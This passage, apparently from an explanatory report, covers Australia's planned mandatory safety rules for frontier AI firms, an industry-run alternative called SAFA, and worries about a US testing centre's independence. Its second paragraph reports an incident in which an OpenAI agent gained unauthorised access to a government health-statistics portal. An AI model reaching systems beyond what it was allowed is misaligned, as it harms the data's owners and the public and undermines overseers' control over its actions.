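Australia has gone further towards a mandatory system. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate protections through the Australian AI Standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce the rules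 with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

The plan followed an incident in June in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A review of the case recommended that officials consider compulsory deadlines for reporting such incidents. Under SAFA, the companies' own body would instead decide which incidents they should report and how quickly.

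In Australia, the government would write the duties and could update them as the technology changes. There is no draft law yet, and the government has not said which models it would cover or what a good evaluation involves. Piper Alderman expects those details to come later. A new regulator with few evaluators of its own may well look for existing methods when it decides those details, and by then both the Forum and SAFA could have methods to offer.

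Public bodies can lose their independence too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre has stopped publishing its results, and a government standard is most trustworthy when the institute behind it can publish without political approval.
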